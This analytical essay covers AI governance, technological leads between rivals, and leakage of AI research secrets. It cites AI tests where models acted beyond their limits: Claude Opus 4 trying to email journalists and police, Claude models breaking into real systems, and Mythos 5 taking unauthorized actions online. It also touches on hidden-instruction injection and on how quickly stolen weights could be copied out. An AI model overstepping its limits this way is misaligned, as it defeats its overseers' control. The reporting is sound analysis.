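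| Exemptions | Allow medical AI and self-driving cars | Let state agencies do what others may not |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of chips and surveillance of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would prevent this and give societies time to decide who should control such a system.

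This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks a small group could control it. It is less convincing to someone who expects slower progress, because they would have to accept new government powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come. It also assumes governments would use these powers for their stated purpose. A ruler who feared political challengers more than superintelligence could sign the same treaty and make the same safety arguments.

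Restraint, unlike denial, binds the people who enforce it. By that standard, the draft treaty does well on new training, since the United States and China would have to obey the same limits as everyone else, but less well on existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and their owners could keep running them. A company with a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could legally use only a hundredth as much compute. Countries outside the treaty would also find it very hard to buy AI chips.

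The same suspicion appears in disputes over much smaller restrictions. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to forbid everything that makes open weight models good. Londono (2026) worries more about the state, arguing in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression. A company can have a sincere safety argument for a rule and still profit when the rule stops its competitors, so its motives are poor evidence about whether the rule is justified.

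### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The draft's main safeguard is that rivals would inspect each other. The United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. They could use force only to stop the development of superintelligence, and could not use it to seize territory or change a government.

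Surprise inspections under these rules would need the unanimous agreement of the governing council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Military data centers might get lighter inspections. Barnett thinks governments may refuse intrusive checks there, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear forces. The council would also need unanimity to change policy, so either country could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

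International inspectors would check whether a government was secretly training AI, not how it treated its own citizens. Two authoritarian governments could obey every limit, verify each other's compliance and still use the chip register against domestic opponents. They might even prefer a strict treaty, because without one, foreign competition would make it risky to hold back AI at home.

Domestic law can protect people against their own government. In the United States, that protection depends largely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. The courts treated the program's human-readable code as speech. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, an appeals court agreed in 2000 that such code is protected but said judges should also consider what the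 code does. The Supreme Court never ruled on either case.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training methods, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. The government could therefore probably require a licence to release a model if applicants had proper procedural protections. It would find it much harder to make AI research secret, because courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. On its page for *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the institute calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside its expertise.

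Other lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment would allow restrictions on sharing model weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against spreading dangerous weights would survive because it targets what the weights do. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech", which would make restrictions much harder to defend. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections whichever side is right. Without them, officials could use licences to punish companies whose views they disliked. The protections would include clear criteria, quick decisions and the right to appeal to a court.

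Such protections would make a ban harder to abuse but also less effective. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI, and a limit that must fall by a factor of three or more each year would need frequent changes. The research ban keeps the compute limits from becoming useless within a few years, but it is also the part most likely to fail in court. A government without independent courts could enforce the ban more easily, but its citizens would have no protection if it used the ban against them.

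## How long technological leads last

Technological leads between major powers have lasted from a few months to more than thirty years. Denying a technology to a capable rival seldom stops it for good, so the value of denial depends largely on how long the delay lasts. In most 2026 estimates, the best Chinese AI models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones. That is a short lead by historical standards, although the American advantage in chips is much larger.

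### Ways to measure a lead

Researchers usually measure a technological lead by how long ago the leader could first do what the follower can do now, because nobody can know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability until it gets there. The time needed to catch up will differ from this measure if the follower advances faster or slower than the leader did. For example, a country that can first do in 2026 what the leader could first do in 2023 is three years behind. If it then advances twice as fast as the leader did, it will reach the leader's 2026 level in a year and a half.

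The length of a lead also depends on which event marks its end. The United States tested a fission bomb four years before the Soviet Union. By the usual estimates, it had 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953, six years before the Soviets did, and the Soviet stockpile did not surpass the American one until about 1978, more than thirty years after the first American test.

It can be hard to say when a challenger has matched the leader's performance. In November 1952 the United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage. The device was the size of a small building, too large for any aircraft to carry. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and was small enough for an aircraft to carry. But it was about one twenty-fifth as powerful, and its design left little room to increase that. The Soviets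 tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. The American lead was either nine months or three years, depending on whether the 1953 bomb counts as a match.

| Technology and event | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
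| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first dropped from an aircraft | Soviet Union, November 1955 | United States, May 1956 | 6 months |
| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Spy satellite, first film returned to Earth | United States, August 1960 | Soviet Union, April 1962 | 20 months |
| Early-warning radar, national network guiding fighters | Britain, 1939 | Germany, about 1941 | About 2 years |
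| Stealth aircraft, first flight | United States, December 1977 | Russia, January 2010 | 32 years |
| Stealth aircraft, in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

### Why stealth lasted and radar did not

In a US Air Force thesis, *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017) compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth. He looked at four conditions: the political rivalry, each side's scientific and industrial capacity, how well the leader kept its secrets, and how well it integrated the technology into its forces. Stealth gave a longer advantage than radar.

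Britain's lead in radar came from the last of these conditions. The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had built the first practical radar in 1904, and in the late 1930s German sets were at least as good as British ones. But Britain connected its coastal stations to control rooms that could send fighters towards approaching bombers, which helped it win the Battle of Britain in 1940. Germany already had the equipment and engineers, so it could build a similar system soon after British bombers gave it a reason to.

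Stealth aircraft were much harder to copy. The American programme began in 1974 and aimed to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by 90%. That distance varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section (how large it appears to radar), so designers had to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. If a follower made its aircraft's cross-section only 100 times smaller, radar could detect that aircraft from about three times as far away as the American one.

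The theory behind stealth aircraft was not secret. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published some of the mathematics in 1962, and American designers used it. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) says other countries struggled with the manufacturing. Workers had to shape unusual panels with extreme precision and handle radar-absorbing materials that changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. The two companies that built the aircraft kept designers and production staff in the same facility, so workers could tell designers when they couldn't build a design. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced aircraft division, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier spy plane even from the blueprints, because they couldn't work titanium well enough.

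But the American lead in stealth also lasted because few capable rivals were trying to match it. The United States developed stealth to fight the Soviet Union and then, as Brow points out, used it mainly against much weaker countries, beginning with Iraq in 1991. The Soviet Union collapsed at the end of that year, and Russian military spending fell sharply. The 34 years in the table partly measure how long it took a rich and determined competitor to appear.

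An opponent can also reduce an advantage without copying the technology. In 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft with a missile system that the Soviets had designed around 1960. Serbia had no stealth aircraft, so a table of first flights does not show this reduction in the American advantage.

### How quickly firms and countries imitate

Companies learn about each other's inventions quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and reported in 1985 that competitors usually knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year of its development. They learned from departing employees, suppliers, customers, conferences and studying the product. Information about processes leaked somewhat more slowly than information about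 products, since competitors can buy a product and take it apart.

A competitor that learns how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. In 1981 Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much money as the original developers and took about 70 percent as long. If a product took three years to develop and its details leaked a year after it was finished, a competitor that started work then would finish its own version about three years after the leader.

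Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measured how long companies had a market to themselves. They studied 46 major products that American companies introduced between 1887 and 1986, including the phonograph and the microwave oven. The average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attributed much of the decline to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms.

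This is strong evidence that commercial leads became shorter, but how much shorter is less certain. The data end in 1986, so a 33-year monopoly could appear for a product from 1900 but not for one from 1975. Agarwal and Gort also studied products that became important, which competitors most want to copy.

Technologies have spread between countries much more slowly. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn traced 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones sooner. These figures measure use, not the ability to build. A country can import cars or computers for decades without making any, which leaves it exposed if a supplier stops selling.

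Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poorer countries had been catching up with richer ones in how soon they first adopted a technology, but falling further behind in how widely they used it. A challenger can therefore catch up in first demonstrating a technology while falling further behind in how much of it it has.

### Whether complexity now slows imitation

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate, even as information has become easier to steal. They mainly compare two challengers, Germany and China. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had its own version in service less than three years later. China began working towards an equivalent of the American F-22 stealth fighter in the 1990s and had access to stolen American designs. Its J-20 entered service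 in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and China still lacked a suitable engine of its own for it.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. An American fighter of the late 1950s had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 has more than 5 million. When a system has hundreds of thousands of parts, a small change to one can cause failures in others. Engineers learn to prevent these failures through years of testing, and a spy who steals the final design doesn't gain that experience. In their account, Germany could build battleships quickly because its existing shipyards and steelworks already had most of the skills it needed.

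One objection is that the difference between the two cases may come partly from the followers' starting points. Germany was one of the world's leading industrial countries in 1906, while China was still poor in the 1990s. China has also narrowed the gap since 2019. It now puts Chinese engines in the J-20 and has probably built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, although the United States also has a large fleet of F-35s.

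The evidence for faster diffusion and for slower imitation mostly concerns different things. Ideas, consumer products and the use of technology spread faster than they did a century ago, but the ability to manufacture the most complex systems may spread more slowly because followers have more to learn. AI includes both kinds of technology. Like stealth aircraft, ASML's lithography machines require a great deal of tacit knowledge, while a published model can reach every country in a day.

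### Leads that historians miss

Lists of past technological leads mostly include famous technologies that a rival eventually matched. They tend to leave out leads that have not ended and near-ties, such as the German and British jet fighters that both entered combat in the summer of 1944. No other country has landed people on the Moon since the United States did in 1969, but the length of that lead shows little about how hard it was to match, because the Soviet Union stopped trying in the 1970s.

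Leaving out unfinished leads can make all leads look short. If half of all leads lasted five years and half lasted fifty, a researcher who counted only those that began after 1990 and had ended by 2026 would find only five-year leads.

Leads can also be missing from the historical record because they were kept secret. By 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had invented the main methods of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics published the same methods in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. Also in 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack codes, which they kept quiet at the American government's request. Academics published it around 1990. Historians know about these leads only because someone disclosed them, and the most closely guarded ones may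 still be secret.

### The gap between AI models in 2026

AI leads are easier to date than most technological leads because testers can give many models the same tasks. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) described a statistical method that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). Testers then look for the date when American models had the same ability as the Chinese model.

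In that evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have had about a 93 percent chance. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

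The choice of tests can change the estimated lead by half a year. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was only about two months behind. CAISI found a longer gap, partly because it used tests that developers could not have trained on. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another computer language, they scored 44 and 78 percent.

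Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Epoch AI found, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects these estimates. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons largely overlap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, give further estimates:

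| Published | Tester | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyberattacks | 4 |
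| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models, narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | 6–7 |

These figures do not show a clear trend. According to The Decoder, AISI put the gap in cyber skills at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. The October gap was longer partly because of when Epoch AI measured it. A gap shrinks on the day a follower releases a model and then grows until the follower's next release. GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month when Epoch AI made its comparison, so the gap on release day would have been more than a month shorter.

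The leaders were also moving fast. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, between two GPT models from March and April, while the best closed models had already reached 171. In November the best overall score rose to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

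Other reports describe the gap as almost closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. These percentages don't show how long the follower would need to catch up, and a small one can still mean a gap of several months. When two models both solve nearly every problem on a test, their scores are close even if one is much better at harder problems.

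A lead in the quantity of compute may last longer than a lead in model quality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. If China's total multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would take a little over two years to reach the present American total, which would also have grown by then. One of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. A Chinese company may match an American model after seven months and still lack the compute to run nearly as many copies of it.

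Small challengers can also catch up with earlier leading models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. A government that wanted to keep a particular AI ability from its citizens would therefore have had about a year before people could run a model with that ability at home.

### A simple model of a leaking lead

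A lead can settle at a steady length even if the leader always works faster. The following equation is only an illustration, but it shows why:

dG/dt = a − λG

G is the gap between the leader and the follower, measured in years of progress at the follower's own pace. The leader's extra speed is a, so a is 1 if the leader makes two years' worth of progress each year. λ is the share of the gap that leaks to the follower each year. More leaks when the gap is larger because the follower has more to copy.

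The gap stops changing when the leaks cancel the leader's extra speed, at G = a/λ. With a = 1, the gap settles at 2 years if λ is 0.5 and at 10 years if λ is 0.1. If the leader has no extra speed, any leakage shrinks the gap towards zero.

Better secrecy widens a lead gradually. If the gap has settled at 2 years and the leader then cuts λ from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap after t years is 10 − 8e^(−0.1t), which is about 5 years at t = 5 and 7 years at t = 10. AI-run research might lower λ further if fewer people needed to know how it worked.

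A steady gap does not show how much is leaking. Epoch AI put open-weight models 8 index points behind closed ones in early 2026. If open-weight developers would gain 4 points a year less than the leaders without any leaks, then λ, the yearly rate at which leaks close the gap, would be 0.5. If they would gain 8 points less, λ would be 1. Both cases produce the same 8-point gap, but stopping all leaks would widen it by 4 points a year in the first case and 8 in the second. A successful crackdown on distillation would give some evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

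Equipment can leak to challengers, just as knowledge can. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Stopping the smuggling would reduce leaks and also increase the leader's speed advantage, because Chinese developers would have fewer chips for their own research.

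The least certain assumption is that leaks keep growing in proportion to the gap. A follower can absorb only so much at once, as the Soviet Union's trouble with Western electronics suggests. Suppose the leader's faster progress would add one year to the gap each year without leaks, and the follower could never gain more than 0.8 years of progress from leaks each year. A large gap would then keep growing by at least 0.2 years every year. Small leads would still disappear or level off, but a leader that got far enough ahead would stay ahead.

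### Holding back the best technology

A leader can also reduce leaks by not using its best technology. In a model from Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore's 2012 paper on military technology, rivals learn from what the dominant state deploys, so it can sometimes keep its lead longer by deploying something less advanced than it could build.

Suppose a country has weapon A in service and a better weapon, B, in the laboratory. Weapon A gives it an advantage worth 10 a year and B would give it 16, but rivals take four years to copy any weapon they see. If the country deploys B now, it gets 64 over four years, and then its advantage is gone. If it uses A until rivals have copied it and then deploys B, it gets 40 and then 64, for a total of 104 over eight years.

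Waiting is a mistake if rivals are likely to invent B themselves. If they would have it in four years, the country would get only 40 by waiting, compared with 64 by deploying B at once. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as the chance of independent invention is below 62.5 percent. A high risk of war in the next few years would also favour deploying B, since the country could not use it in battle while it was still in the laboratory.

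Britain followed a similar policy at sea in the nineteenth century. The Admiralty had the largest fleet and was reluctant to make it obsolete, so it often let other countries introduce new kinds of warship and then built more of them. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in November 1859, and Britain launched a larger and faster one thirteen months later. The policy worked because British shipyards could build faster than French ones.

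The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, but the United States government did not acknowledge it until 1988 and flew it mostly at night. A government gives up less by hiding a weapon meant for a future war than a company does by hiding a product that has to earn money.

AI companies have to weigh the income from selling access to a model against what competitors can learn from its answers through distillation. But a company can also use its best model only inside its own laboratories, to write software and improve the next model, which gives it some of the benefit of the technology without exposing it to distillation. The published gaps of several months compare models that testers could examine, so they would not include any additional lead that a company was keeping to itself.

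## Whether AI-run research stops knowledge from leaking

If AI systems did most of an organization's research, fewer people could take its knowledge to a competitor. But anyone who stole those systems would get the means to do more research as well as the existing results. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, yet in late 2026 OpenAI largely matched one of Anthropic's most closely guarded discoveries about a month after Anthropic made it.

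### Six leak channels

| Leak channel | Past example | Likely effect of AI-run research |
|---|---|---|
| Departing staff | Samuel Slater took British spinning methods to Rhode Island | Fewer people know the methods |
| Publication | The Smyth Report described plutonium production | Less pressure to publish |
| Purchased products | Chinese companies trained models on Claude's answers | The best model may never go on sale |
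| Suppliers | A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor | Fewer contractors, but the same chipmakers |
| Espionage | Klaus Fuchs described the implosion bomb to the Soviets | One theft can include the researchers |
| Knowing that something is possible | Hiroshima | Little change |

People who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them, so the risk depends heavily on how many people know a secret. A country with 50 weapons designers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of leaving for a rival, would almost certainly lose at least one within ten years. If only five people knew the secret, the chance of losing any of them would be about 40 percent. AI systems can't leave for a rival. The remaining staff might also know less than researchers do now, because someone who reads summaries of an AI system's work may learn that a method succeeded without learning how to repeat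 it.

AI companies began publishing less before AI did much of their research. Google described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training methods, citing competition and safety. Many human researchers want to publish because papers help their careers. A company that relied on AI researchers would no longer face pressure from its staff to publish.

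A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model in-house, but it then has to pay for its chips with revenue from older models or with money from investors or a government.

Suppliers can leak even when a company's own staff are careful. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get into models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. AI could do some of such contractors' work, but an AI company would still need outsiders to make its chips and often to run its data centers. A cloud provider that hosts a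 model has physical access to the machines that store its weights.

### Exclusive access and unreleased models

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect fewer organizations to build the best AI. Training costs are rising, governments may merge projects to improve security, and the first project to automate its own research may pull far ahead. That project could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

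They also expect fewer people inside each organization to have access to its most powerful models. Today a company has to give its researchers access to powerful models for their work. Once AI does that work, the company could shut most researchers out, and a few executives or officials might be the only people who know what its best models can do.

Companies already use new models for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues point out that this delay will matter much more if progress speeds up. If research ran at four times its old pace, a six-month lead would equal two years of progress at the old pace, though the follower would still be only six months behind on the calendar. Stolen methods would also go out of date sooner, and a spy might need six months to steal one and get it working.

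In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built "Model 2", a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily to write software, carry out long tasks and generate data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Competitors therefore could not distill it.

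When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. That September, California passed a law that makes large developers send state officials summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from internal use, but it does not make them publish what the models can do. Parts of the federal government know more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public had known. The government has rejected or pulled back several of these models. So the small group that Davidson and colleagues worry about, those with knowledge of the best models, already includes some officials.

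### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings:

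- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
- AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR called this a guess, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff saw "signs of life".

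If both central estimates are right, AI adds about 0.8 years of progress, at the old pace, to each year of work. That is a large effect, but Anthropic still depends on people who could leave and take what they know with them.

The estimate rests largely on an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It is also unclear how well these tests measure real-world usefulness.

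The estimate depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. A competitor or government that could test only public models might therefore miss the acceleration.

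Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, because a competitor that knew which parts of the work AI had and had not sped up could put its chips and staff where they would help most.

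The published conclusion also helps competitors. A company that doubted whether AI could speed up its research now has an outside estimate that AI sped up Anthropic's, so it can invest with more confidence. Anthropic could have prevented this only by keeping METR out or suppressing its conclusion, and then nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its safety claims.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given the public a less complete account of the speed-up than it gave METR. Its August risk report said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed that. The two versions are compatible, but readers of the public one could not tell how close the company was to a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures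 from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Stealing the researchers

Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of a bomb, but they still needed their own scientists to build it. A model that can do research has that skill in its weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow, without spending ten years training each expert. AI researchers also work almost entirely in text and code, so a thief who copied a company's files might get an unusually complete record of what the company had tried.

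The size of the weights gives defenders some protection. Kimi K3's weights fill 5.6 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 12 hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a limit of this kind held the thief to one megabyte a second, copying 5.6 terabytes would take 65 days, giving defenders much more time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each would need only 16 days.

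Current defences are probably too weak to stop a determined government. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, but it needs level 4 or 5 to resist state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

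Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own August report had said its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. The report listed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

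The security measures that Brianna Rosen recommends for OpenAI and Anthropic could slow the development of new models, Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. In the simple model of a leaking lead, a company that halved its leaks but also halved its speed advantage would end up with the same lead as before.

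Automation could ease this trade-off. The Soviet Union had to feed and house about 700,000 people in its closed nuclear cities, whereas automated researchers could all run inside one isolated data center. Models that are good at finding software flaws could also check the company's own systems for them. No leading company has publicly shown that it can keep out a capable state this way.

AI systems that do research could leak secrets themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email journalists and the police when it came across apparent fraud. A ruler who used AI for secret work would want to train this behaviour out of it, but training is not fully reliable. Outsiders can also trick an AI system by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it reads.

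In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in a test's setup gave them internet access. Days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a later analysis of its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of these incidents is known to have exposed research secrets, but they show that a company cannot assume its AI workers will stay within its limits, especially with internet access.

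### How quickly rivals get the same results

Even if secrecy stops competitors from copying a discovery, they can still make it independently. In the clearest recent case, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the government in the summer of 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken any encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The companies and the government kept this from the public for months.

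In October, Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, a common method of protecting data online. OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), which relays a New York Times report based on unnamed sources. The companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had made the discoveries independently. If so, secrecy gave Anthropic a lead of about a month over a competitor with similar models and plenty of chips.

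AI-run research may make such coincidences more common. Two human teams may have different training and interests, but two companies with similar models can give those models the same famous problems and have thousands of copies try many approaches at once.

Officials asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did (Constantin 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*). The government then had to reveal part of the secret itself to protect people. On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also listed methods that operators of the most sensitive networks should remove, including some that commonly protect websites (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).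 From these disclosures, any foreign government could learn that the work was promising and roughly where to look.

Other AI results have spread in days or months too:

| Result | First | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reasons at length before answering | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, July 2025 | 2 days |
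| Weakness in elliptic curve cryptography | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | About 1 month |
| Building complete software exploits without human help | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | About 5 months |

The first case is a good test of secrecy because OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek still produced a model that performed about as well on several mathematics and programming tests, and it published the weights and the method. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so DeepSeek's work may not have been fully independent. The two-day gap at the Olympiad is less impressive than it looks, since both companies were working on the same problems and announced their scores soon after the contest.

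The table also includes only cases in which a follower succeeded. If a company made a discovery in 2025 and kept it secret, and nobody else has made it, the discovery would not appear there. The encryption findings might have stayed hidden longer if they had not put so many people at risk.

Followers can also use AI for research, including open-weight models that are only months behind the best. Suppose a leader and a follower start out doing research at the same speed. If AI then doubles the leader's speed and an older model makes the follower 60 percent faster, the leader is only 25 percent faster than the follower. A leader that automated its research would pull far ahead only if its AI became much better at research than the models its followers could build, download or steal.

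### Limited compute for experiments

AI researchers may run out of chips for experiments before they run out of ideas. A developer often has to train a large model to find out whether a new method will work in one. Work that AI has not sped up can also slow overall progress. In an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit if such work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding, instant coding could at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

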